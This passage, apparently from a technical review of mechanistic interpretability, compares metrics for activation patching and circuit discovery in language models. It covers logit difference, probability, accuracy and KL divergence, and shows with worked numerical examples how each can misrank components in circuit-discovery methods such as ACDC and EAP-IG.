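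They also measured how well each search identified the connections in the published IOI circuit. For ACDC, replacing KL divergence with logit difference cut the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.59. On a task about completing Python documentation, the same change made almost no difference, with scores of 0.98 and 0.97. An older method, which scores every component once from gradients and ignores the sign, did slightly better on IOI with logit difference (0.84) than with KL divergence (0.79). This suggests that much of the problem comes from repeatedly deleting connections to raise the score. Ranking components once by the absolute size of their effects still places strong negative components near the top.

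One fix is to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximizing it. Conmy and colleagues tried this in an early version of ACDC and found it unstable. During one run, the circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0, around a target of about 3.55. Whenever the circuit was above the target, the algorithm discarded components that it would have kept below the target. The result therefore depended on the order in which the algorithm tested connections.

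A circuit that lacks the model's negative components can closely match its logit difference while also missing much of the helpful effect. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 2.44, giving 3.56. A circuit with only three-fifths of the helpful effect and no negative heads would score 3.6 and look complete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

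In Wang and colleagues' own results, the full circuit of 26 heads missed the model's average logit difference by 0.46, while a simpler circuit, which left out the negative and backup name movers, missed it by only 0.1. By this score alone, the simpler circuit is the better explanation. To show that it was less complete, they had to disable further heads in both the simpler circuit and the full model, after which the two behaved very differently.

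Newer evaluations measure a circuit's task performance separately from its similarity to the full model. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both measures that Mueller and colleagues proposed for the *MIB* benchmark. The first is higher when a circuit preserves task performance, and the second measures how far circuits of different sizes are from the full model's behaviour. A circuit with a logit difference of 15 would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

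Even a score based on closeness to the full model can rank the wrong circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found pairs in which the better-scoring circuit matched fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts. Their main counts use KL divergence, but the same reversals occurred with logit difference. The intervention is part of the cause, because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected reversals disappeared.

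### Two ways to calculate the 87% figure

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit measures faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full model's. They averaged the logit difference over all prompts for the circuit and for the model, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. The circuit's average was lower by 0.46, which is 13% of the model's average.

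Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, pointed out that one could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. With $f$ for the circuit's logit difference on a prompt and $m$ for the full model's, the two calculations are:

$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{\mathbb{E}[m]} \qquad\qquad \text{average of ratios} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f}{m}\right]$$

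The second calculation gave a much higher result for the same circuit. To see how this can happen, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 4.8 and 0.6. The ratio of the averages is 2.7/3.1, or 87%. The individual ratios are 80% and 300%, so their average is 190%.

The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with each prompt weighted in proportion to the model's own logit difference. The second prompt therefore gets only 3% of the weight in the ratio of averages, but half in the average of ratios. Both are valid, but they measure different things. The ratio of averages measures the circuit's share of the total effect. The average of ratios measures how well the circuit does on a typical prompt, though a few prompts on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate it.

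Miller and colleagues found several such prompts, with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. For example, a model difference of 0.01 and a circuit difference of 2 would give a score of 20,000%. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

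Other choices in the calculation also affected the score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the text, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections at those positions, which matches the description more closely, the median score was well over 100%. Scores also depended on which name came first in the sentence, and rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations. The 87% figure therefore depends on the testing procedure as well as the circuit.

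In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) partly defend the circuits. They argue that the variation between prompts is largely harmless, because the most extreme scores tend to come from prompts on which the full model's behaviour is weak. The score's denominator is then small, which inflates an ordinary mismatch. This explains scores in the thousands of percent, but it explains wide variation among ordinary prompts less convincingly.

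The problem is hardest to avoid when a researcher wants to explain a single answer, because there are no other prompts to average over. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, found recovered fractions of 2.15 and −1.57 for circuits on individual multiple-choice questions. They propose a score that stays between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{circuit}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

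The new scale treats overshooting the model as an error equal to falling short by the same amount. The circuit that scored 2.15 now scores 0. The drawback is that every circuit further from the model than the corrupted run also scores 0, no matter how much further it is.

Normalising effects before averaging them, rather than after, can also change how components rank. Suppose the gap between clean and corrupted scores is 8 on one prompt and 0.4 on another. Head A raises the logit difference by 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, while head B raises it by 0.4 and 0.2. Head A has the larger average effect, 1.0 against 0.3. But dividing each effect by that prompt's gap before averaging gives head A 0.125 and head B 0.275, so head B ranks higher. Averaging before dividing avoids this, and so does leaving out prompts on which the model hardly shows the behaviour.

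### Choosing the answer tokens

The calculations so far use the single pair of tokens that IOI provides, but many tasks have several correct answers. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a plausible end year. Any token from "64" to "99" is right, and any from "00" to "63" is wrong. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares the total probability of the right tokens with that of the wrong ones.

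Another option is to add up logits. For subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues describe subtracting the sum of all the plural verbs' logits from the sum of all the singular verbs' logits. This is safe only if the two sets are the same size. The greater-than example has 36 right tokens and 64 wrong ones, so adding 1 to every logit would lower the score by 28 without changing the model's output. Using the mean of each set removes this problem. Both sums and means give every token in a set equal weight, including tokens the model would almost never produce, whereas summed probabilities depend mainly on the most likely tokens.

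For tasks with several categories, some researchers compare one category with the mean of the others. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reports its confidence in an answer by choosing a phrase such as "Almost certain". Their metric takes the logit of the class $k$ that the model chose in the clean run and subtracts the mean logit of the other $K-1$ classes:

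$$m = z_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} z_j$$

They replaced the activations for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, so that the model could no longer evaluate whether the answer was right. The metric fell to nearly zero. Restoring a single activation at the line break just after the answer recovered some of the confidence, which suggested that the model had already stored an evaluation of the answer there.

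Averaging the other classes' logits can hide a change in the strongest competitor. With ten classes, a patch that raises the runner-up's logit by 3 lowers the metric by only 0.33, even if it changes the model's answer. The metric also doesn't identify which class the model has moved to. In the corrupted run, a value near zero meant only that the original class's logit was about average, but the model had switched to the lowest confidence class. Kumaran and colleagues could see this switch because they also recorded the reported confidence and how often the first token changed.

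The logit difference can also fail when answers are longer than one token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) follows the original versions of its tasks in using only the first token of multi-token names, which works when the first tokens differ. If the answers are "South Africa" and "South Korea", and both begin with the token "South", the logit difference is zero in every run and the metric cannot detect any component's effect. Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording their prompt so that each confidence class began with a different token.

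Scoring the whole answer is possible, but it loses some of the advantages of logit difference. The log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. When one phrase's total is subtracted from another's, the softmax denominators cancel only while the preceding text is the same. After the first token that differs, each token has its own denominator, which depends on the whole vocabulary. The score is then no longer a simple sum of what components add to one residual stream, and a component that affects unrelated words can change it.

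Open-ended behaviours such as refusal or flattery have no natural pair of answers. A researcher can choose tokens to represent the behaviour, such as "I" for refusing and "Here" for complying. The logit difference still cancels anything that raises both tokens' logits equally, but it has the same weakness as the first-token refusal score and needs the same test on hard controls.

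## Probability, accuracy and their known failures

Some behaviours have a right answer but no obvious wrong answer to compare it with. A researcher can then score the right answer alone, using its probability $p$. A component's effect is the change in that probability when the researcher patches it:

$$\text{effect} = p_{\text{patched}}(r) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(r)$$

Here $r$ is the correct token. *Log-probability* takes the logarithm of each probability before subtracting, so it measures relative change. Discrete metrics depend only on how the correct token ranks against other tokens. *Rank* is its position in the whole vocabulary, and *top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts on which it ranks first. *Beyond Patching* also reports the correct token's probability minus the incorrect token's. This difference stays between −1 and 1, so it is easier to compare across prompts than a logit difference.

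### Closer to what the model will say

Probability measures how often a model will give an answer if the model samples tokens directly from its probabilities. An answer with a probability of 0.49 will then appear about 49% of the time. If the model always picks the most likely token, top-1 accuracy measures how often it answers correctly. A logit difference measures neither frequency. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why telling a model not to use a word can backfire. It copies activations, one layer at a time, from a run without the prohibition into a run with it, and measures the change in the word's probability. This is a natural metric because the study aims to explain that probability.

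A destructive patch also scores lower on probability than on logit difference. In the earlier table of patches, the destructive patch recovered half of the logit difference but only about 5% of the lost probability. But the patch that suppressed the wrong answer, which may be a real part of the mechanism, recovered even less of the probability. Probability also loses this advantage when a researcher inserts corrupted activations into a clean run, because damage then lowers the right answer's probability too.

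A model's next-token probabilities can disagree with the answer it writes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose between candidates and to name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, then added the missing fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B switched its written choice to the candidate it had rejected. When forced to answer with a single letter, it gave that candidate a probability of only 0.079, up from 0.055 before the fact was added. An irrelevant sentence raised the probability more, to 0.089. Across the whole experiment, changing where the added sentence appeared moved the written choices and the single-letter probabilities in opposite directions in four of six comparisons.

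### Equal contributions, unequal credit

Adding $x$ to a token's logit multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^x$. The new probability is:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^x}{1 - p + p\,e^x}$$

The gain therefore depends heavily on where the probability started. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct logit and changes nothing else:

| Starting probability | New probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
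|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.015 | 1.3 points | 1.99 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 46 points | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.997 | 1.7 points | 0.02 |

The head makes the same contribution in every row, raising the logit difference by 2 each time. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that probability-based plots are too sharp because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and shrink them elsewhere.

Measuring effects in probability instead of logits need not change how heads rank on a single prompt. If heads differ only in how much they raise the correct answer's logit, a larger rise always produces a higher probability. The ranking can change when the researcher averages over prompts. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.002 on one prompt and 0.27 on another. Head A adds 2 to the answer's logit on the first prompt only, and head B adds 1 on the second prompt only. Head A has twice the average effect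 in logits, but head B has about 18 times the average effect in probability.

Probability can also make independent components appear to work together. If the correct token starts at a probability of 0.002 and two heads each add 2 to its logit, patching either head alone raises the probability by 1.3 percentage points, but patching both raises it by 9.7. Zhang and Nanda found a similar gap in GPT-2 XL. When they patched several neighbouring MLP layers at once and measured probability, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The nonlinear relation between logits and probability can't be the whole explanation, because the peak under logit difference was also typically at least 20% higher than the sum.

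Log-probability fixes the problem at the low end but not at the high end. It hardly changes once the model is nearly certain, as the last row of the table shows. It also rises when a head boosts every name or lowers some other likely token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which patches Qwen3-4B, reports the log-probabilities of both answers next to their logit difference, so readers can see which answer's log-probability changed.

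A separation check can't help a researcher choose between probability and log-probability. Taking a logarithm preserves the order of the scores, so the two metrics have the same AUROC on any set of positives and controls. They can still rank components differently. In the example above, head B ranks first under probability and head A ranks first under log-probability.

### Accuracy and the component that crosses the line

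Accuracy is the extreme case of the threshold problem because it changes only when the top token changes. Suppose that in the corrupted run the correct answer is 3 logits behind the leading token, and that restoring either of two heads adds 2 logits to the correct answer. Restoring one head alone leaves the answer wrong, so both heads score zero. If the researcher restores one head and then the other, the entire gain in accuracy is assigned to the second.

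Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem, because the gap varies between prompts and a head that adds 2 will change the answer wherever the gap is smaller than 2. But the head's score then depends on how many prompts have a gap that small.

Top-1 accuracy can miss effects that other metrics detect. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They disrupted the model's recall of a fact by adding noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the contribution of one expert in layer 44. This raised the correct token's logit difference by 0.46 on average, about half the increase from restoring the layer's whole expert block. The correct token's probability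 improved in 67.2% of 128 test cases and its rank in 65.6%, but it never became the model's first choice, so the expert's measured effect on top-1 accuracy would have been zero.

Rank is finer than accuracy, but it also has thresholds. Heimersheim and Nanda tracked the answer to "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium. The rank-based score jumped around layer 15, where the answer passed the last tokens ranked above it, and didn't reflect any of the other changes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies why models miscount letters, reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. It uses logit difference to locate components and adds a probability gap to measure how far the model's actual answer has displaced the correct one.

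Researchers can make an answer-based score less misleading. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a changed answer only if the two possible answers together receive at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that merely break the model. It also reports the recovered fraction of the logit difference.

### The floor under negative components

Probabilities can't go below zero, which makes negative components hard to find. Restoring a negative component in a corrupted run should lower the right answer's probability, but the corruption has often brought it close to zero already.

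Zhang and Nanda showed this on the IOI task. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer kept an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The heads' effects had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the lower detection line at:

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

The probability metric missed head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. The head scored −0.022, although it had removed nearly three-quarters of the probability it could have removed. The other negative name mover, head 10.7, passed the detection threshold, and logit difference detected both.

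A negative head had to be about three times as strong as a helpful head to be detected, even though the detection rule looks symmetrical. This estimate treats the averages as a single prompt. A helpful head had to raise the probability from 0.03 to 0.063, which takes a rise of about 0.8 in the correct logit, while a negative head had to lower it to 0.003, which takes a fall of about 2.3.

Stronger corruption makes this worse. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the original answer's probability was 0.0005, and probability detected neither of the two negative name movers that logit difference found. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the first two names, probability detected only one of the five heads that logit difference had found, head 9.9.

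Zhang and Nanda also corrupted the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the model's representation of the second "John". This left the right answer with a probability of 0.13, which gave it more room to fall, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. But the metric also flagged head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the early layers, which include head 0.10.

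Dividing by the starting probability doesn't remove the floor either. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, used a metric based on relative changes in probability. Zhang and Nanda found that the metric's very sharp peaks came largely from tiny denominators. A rise from 0.0005 to 0.05 counts as an increase of 9,900%, while no fall can exceed 100%.

Using log-probability helps because it has no lower limit, so a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 counts as −1.3. Patching in the other direction also helps, because the right name has a probability of about 0.48 in the clean run, which can rise when a negative head stops working. *MURANO* (2026) patched GPT-2 small in this direction, and the two negative name movers had the two largest positive effects of the heads it tested. It measured these effects by logit difference, so it confirms the heads' role but doesn't test probability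 as a metric.

The floor follows from arithmetic, so it applies to current models as much as to GPT-2. The problem may be worse in stronger models, which are likely to put more probability on the corrupted prompt's answer and less on the original one.

### Where a model processes facts

The choice between probability and logit difference also affects a well-known claim about factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed that models like GPT-2 XL recall facts in their middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in"). They added noise to the subject, restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and measured the probability of the correct answer.

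Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five MLP layers at a time at every token position. They corrupted the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar one, such as another landmark. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
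|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With the original noise and the original metric, the last token had the larger effect. Changing only the metric reversed the order. This is likely because probability exaggerates large effects that start from a low baseline. In the earlier example, doubling a contribution from 2 logits to 4 multiplied the gain in probability by nearly eight. Zhang and Nanda also found that probability favoured the last subject token in GPT-J.

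These results weaken the claim that recall is concentrated at the last subject token, but they don't show that this token is unimportant. When the researchers replaced the subject and measured logit difference, the last subject token still had a slightly larger effect than the middle tokens. The claim about middle layers depends more on the type of corruption. At the last subject token, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacement did, whichever metric they used. Zhang and Nanda don't go as far as calling the noise results illusory.

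Later studies repeated the original method on newer models, with mixed results. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in probability at the last subject token. The largest effects were in early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, as expected, but in early attention layers in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. But cutting off those attention layers barely reduced the effect, so Choe and colleagues ran a different test, blocking each module's output and examining the words the model then predicted. That test also implicated attention.

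Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts through Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early peak at the last subject token, mainly in early-to-middle MLP layers. To check whether the starting probability distorted this result, they sorted the facts into three groups by the model's confidence in the clean run. The peak stayed in the same place across groups, but its height changed. In one diffusion model, it rose from 17.7% recovery for the facts the model was least confident about to 31.0% for those it was most confident about.

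That check addresses part of the objection to probability. Park and Jo also estimated effects in the two diffusion models from gradients of the log-probability, and these too were largest at the last subject token. Their editing experiments gave some independent support. When they changed the models' weights to alter a fact and read the resulting text, edits worked best at the last subject token, though they also worked well at the first. But neither study compared the subject's tokens by logit difference, which had reversed their order in GPT-2 XL. Lu and colleagues used logit difference but restored activations only at the end of the prompt. The importance of the last subject token is therefore well supported in newer models, but its share of the total effect remains uncertain.

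### When probability or accuracy is the better choice

Accuracy suits confirmatory patching, where detecting partial effects matters less. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against discrete metrics for exploration but accept them for confirmation, because accuracy is in some sense what researchers care about.

Geng and colleagues use a version of accuracy as the final test in their comparison of circuits. For most tasks, they count how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts, including when the model is wrong. The published IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of answers, but it kept only 87% of the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test, which replaced the rest of the model differently. These results are compatible because a circuit can lose some of the model's margin without changing which name comes first, and agreement doesn't measure that loss.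 Geng and colleagues note that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, while a larger change elsewhere can leave it the same.

Probability is a good metric when the behaviour being studied is how often the model produces a given output. It also suits tasks with many correct tokens, such as the greater-than task, because summing probabilities avoids the problem that summed logits have when token sets differ in size.

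Before using probability in a sweep, a researcher should check it in the clean and corrupted runs. If the corrupted value is near zero, restoring activations can't reveal negative components. If the clean value is near 1, inserting corrupted activations will understate the effect of the components that keep it high.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, made this kind of check before searching four models, including Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, for how they decide whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. They compared the scores of clean and corrupted prompts under several metrics and chose the difference in average logits. They rejected the difference in average probability because its values were too compressed. Much of that compression came from averaging over sets of 400 to 450 nouns,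 which meant the average probability of a noun could never exceed about 0.0025. Adding the probabilities would have restored the scale, but equal contributions would still not have received equal credit.

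## KL divergence and its known failures

Logit difference and probability both require the researcher to name an answer in advance. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not. It measures how far an intervention has moved the model's whole output distribution from the one it produces on the clean prompt. With $p_i$ for token $i$'s probability in the clean run and $q_i$ for its probability after the intervention:

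$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

When a researcher inserts corrupted activations into a clean run, a component's effect is simply the divergence after patching, because the unpatched run scores zero. When they restore clean activations in a corrupted run, the recovered fraction becomes:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = 1 - \frac{D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{patched}})}{D(p\,\|\,q_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

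### The pruning rule in ACDC

KL divergence is the default metric in ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues use to prune a model down to a circuit. Working back from the output, ACDC tests each connection between components, or edge, in three steps:

1. Replace the activation that the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced circuit's output, averaged over all prompts.
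3. Delete the edge permanently if the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, put it back.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the current circuit and $H'$ for the circuit without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge if:

$$D(G\,\|\,H') - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The main reason to use KL divergence here is that a search guided by a task metric can produce circuits that outperform the model. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's output, including better performance on the task. It is never negative, so reducing it always means matching the model more closely, and it avoids the instability that came from matching the logit difference. It needs no labelled answers, so it works for any next-token prediction. Conmy and colleagues called it the least flawed of the metrics they tried.

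The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the KL divergence, but not the total increase. In one IOI run with $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC kept 443 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges. The threshold alone would have let the 32,480 deletions raise the divergence by up to 129, whereas the published IOI circuit has a divergence of 0.44. A researcher therefore also has to measure the finished circuit's divergence. The threshold also has no natural scale. Conmy and colleagues illustrated their results with thresholds of 0.0575 for IOI, 0.095 for completing Python documentation and 0.56 for continuing repeated text in a two-layer model.

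A circuit that ACDC finds with KL divergence can still fail the task. These are their results for Python documentation, where a four-layer model has to predict the next argument's name:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL search, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL search, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
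| Logit-difference search, $\tau = 0.067$ | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Published circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit prefers a wrong name on average, although the full model prefers the right one. The published circuit, which is about the same size, does almost as badly, so the small number of edges may be a bigger cause than the metric. But the divergence of 1.2 doesn't show that the preference has reversed.

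### Helping and hurting get the same sign

KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the clean run gives the correct name a probability of 0.70, the wrong name 0.10 and another word 0.20, and two patches change these probabilities:

| Run | Correct name | Wrong name | Other word | KL divergence | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
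| Patch A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.039 | −0.85 |
| Patch B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.045 | +0.13 |

Patch A hurts the correct answer and patch B helps it, but both have positive KL divergence, and B's is larger. A sweep that inserts corrupted activations therefore lists helpful and negative components together without distinguishing them.

The ranking of A and B also depends on which distribution comes first in the formula. $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.046 for patch A and 0.038 for patch B, so A is the larger disturbance in this order. If a study reports "the KL divergence" without giving the order, readers can't tell which version was computed.

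Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run lets KL divergence distinguish patches that move the output towards the clean distribution from patches that move it away. But a patch can move the output towards the clean distribution without recovering the answer. In the earlier table, where the clean and corrupted logit differences were +4 and −4, all three patches recovered half of the logit difference. If the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, the recovered fractions under KL divergence are 0.80 for the patch that promotes the right answer, 0.51 for the destructive patch and 0.27 for the patch that suppresses the wrong answer. KL divergence therefore ranks the destructive patch above the one that suppresses the wrong answer, although the two tie on logit difference.

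### Changes unrelated to the behaviour

KL divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task. In the example above, suppose the remaining 0.20 is split evenly between two other words, and patch C changes their probabilities to 0.02 and 0.18. Both names keep their probabilities, so the logit difference does not change. But the KL divergence is 0.102, more than twice the score of either A or B. A sweep could therefore rank a component that chooses between "the" and "a" above one that chooses between the names.

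One remedy is to compute the divergence over the two names only, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Patch A then scores 0.048, patch B 0.001 and patch C zero. This removes the unrelated changes, but the score still doesn't show the direction of the change. The researcher must also specify the answers again, which gives up one of the main advantages of KL divergence.

Unrelated changes also complicate the separation check, whose usual form doesn't work for KL divergence. The check scores the unmodified model on positives and hard controls, but KL divergence compares two outputs. Comparing the unmodified model's output with itself gives zero on every prompt, so positives and controls tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

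A researcher can compare a model's outputs on two matched prompts. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) changed the second "John" to a third name in indirect object identification (IOI) sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.80 to 0.03. The KL divergence between the two outputs would also be above zero, but so would the divergence after changing "store" to "station", which doesn't affect who receives the drink.

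The controls for KL divergence therefore have to be pairs of prompts that differ about as much as the clean and corrupted prompts do but produce the same behaviour. If the divergence is as large for these pairs as for pairs in which the behaviour changes, the metric is mostly measuring differences in wording. The risk is greater for open-ended behaviours such as refusal. A model might begin one helpful answer with "Here" and another with "To", which would produce a large divergence even though it refused neither request.

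### Why the gradient is zero

Attribution patching estimates effects from the gradient of the metric, and KL divergence has no gradient in the unmodified model. Its rate of change with respect to token $j$'s logit is:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_j} = q_j - p_j$$

Without an intervention, $q_j = p_j$ for every token, so all these rates are zero. Activations affect the divergence only through the logits, so the gradient with respect to every activation is also zero. Attribution patching multiplies that gradient by the change in activation, so it returns zero for every component. In practice, rounding errors can leave tiny non-zero values, which a program would still sort into a meaningless ranking.

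Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) identified this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which extends attribution patching to edges, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). They used task metrics instead of KL divergence. The problem arises only when the gradient comes from the clean run, as it does in EAP. Nanda's original recipe takes the gradient from the corrupted run, where the output already differs from the clean one and the gradient is usually not zero.

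Since the first-order estimate vanishes, the leading term is quadratic. Let $\delta$ be the change in an activation, $J$ the matrix of rates at which the logits respond to it, and $\Delta z = J\delta$ the resulting changes in the logits. Then:

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top J^\top\!\left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J\,\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta z)$$

The divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which measures how input tokens influence predictions, shows that the matrix around $\delta$ is the exact second derivative at the unmodified input, because the gradient is zero there and so is the term for the network's curvature. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses the same expansion for small changes to a model's weights.

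KL divergence does not show the direction of an effect because the quadratic form gives the same result when the sign of $\delta$ is reversed. The quadratic form also means that halving a small effect cuts the score to about a quarter.

KL divergence can also score equal logit changes unequally because it weights each token's change in log probability by the token's clean probability. Suppose the correct name has a probability of 0.49 and the wrong name 0.014, roughly as in IOI. Lowering the correct name's logit by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.12, while raising the wrong name's logit by 1 gives only 0.010, even though both changes reduce the logit difference by 1. A sweep by KL divergence can therefore miss heads that mainly keep an unlikely wrong answer unlikely.

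A researcher could calculate the quadratic term for each component. Zhang and Wang do this for log-probability, to correct the usual first-order estimate. For IOI in GPT-2, they achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation by correcting only the components that their reliability score flagged. That score divides the quadratic term by the first-order estimate, and they flag every component whose first-order estimate is zero. With KL divergence in the clean run, the first-order estimate is zero for every component, so they would have to correct them all and would save no computation.

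### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by calculating gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method is called EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to an output. It blends the numerical representations of the two prompts' tokens in $m$ steps:

$$x_k = x_{\text{corrupted}} + \frac{k}{m}\left(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corrupted}}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, m$$

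For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is the change in $u$'s activation times the average gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}\right)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x_k}$$

The model's output on a blended prompt differs from its clean output, so the KL divergence has a nonzero gradient there. The gradient is zero only at the last step, which is the clean prompt itself. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that more than two were enough in their tests.

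A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the clean prompt to 1 at the corrupted one. The full change raises the divergence by $0.5c$. The gradient is $ct$, which is zero at the clean prompt, but its average over the five steps is $0.4c$. More steps bring the estimate closer to $0.5c$.

With many components, the path average doesn't simply estimate each component's separate effect, because blending the prompts changes all the components together. Suppose corrupting a helpful head shifts the output by −3, corrupting a negative head shifts it by +1, and the divergence is half the square of the total shift. Patching the heads separately gives divergences of 4.5 and 0.5. The exact path average gives scores of 3 and −1, which add up to the joint effect of 2. The negative head's score is negative because its shift opposes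 the overall change. The signs of the scores therefore recover some of the missing direction, but only relative to the change between the two prompts.

EAP-IG-KL, the variant of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence as its metric, has performed well. Hanna and colleagues scored circuits by how much of GPT-2 small's task performance they preserved, where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts. For subject-verb agreement, plain EAP with the task metric failed completely until the circuit had 1,000 edges, partly because it missed an essential connection from the input to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG found that connection with both the task metric and KL divergence. On a task that involves naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", the EAP-IG-KL circuit matched the full model's performance at 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit reached only half that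 score.

Later work supports these results, though mostly on small models. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) reports that EAP-IG scored above 0.8 on IOI with about 800 edges using either metric, while EAP peaked below 0.6. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, however, EAP-IG with logit difference levelled off at about 0.6 on IOI, so the exact score depends on more than the method.

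*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared EAP and EAP-IG circuits containing 5% of a model's edges. The EAP-IG circuits had a median score of 0.90, and all 69 scored above 0.3 on the data used to find them. Of the 59 EAP circuits, 17 scored below 0.3, and four did no better than a model with every edge corrupted. These results are evidence for averaging along a path, as EAP-IG does, rather than for KL divergence in particular.

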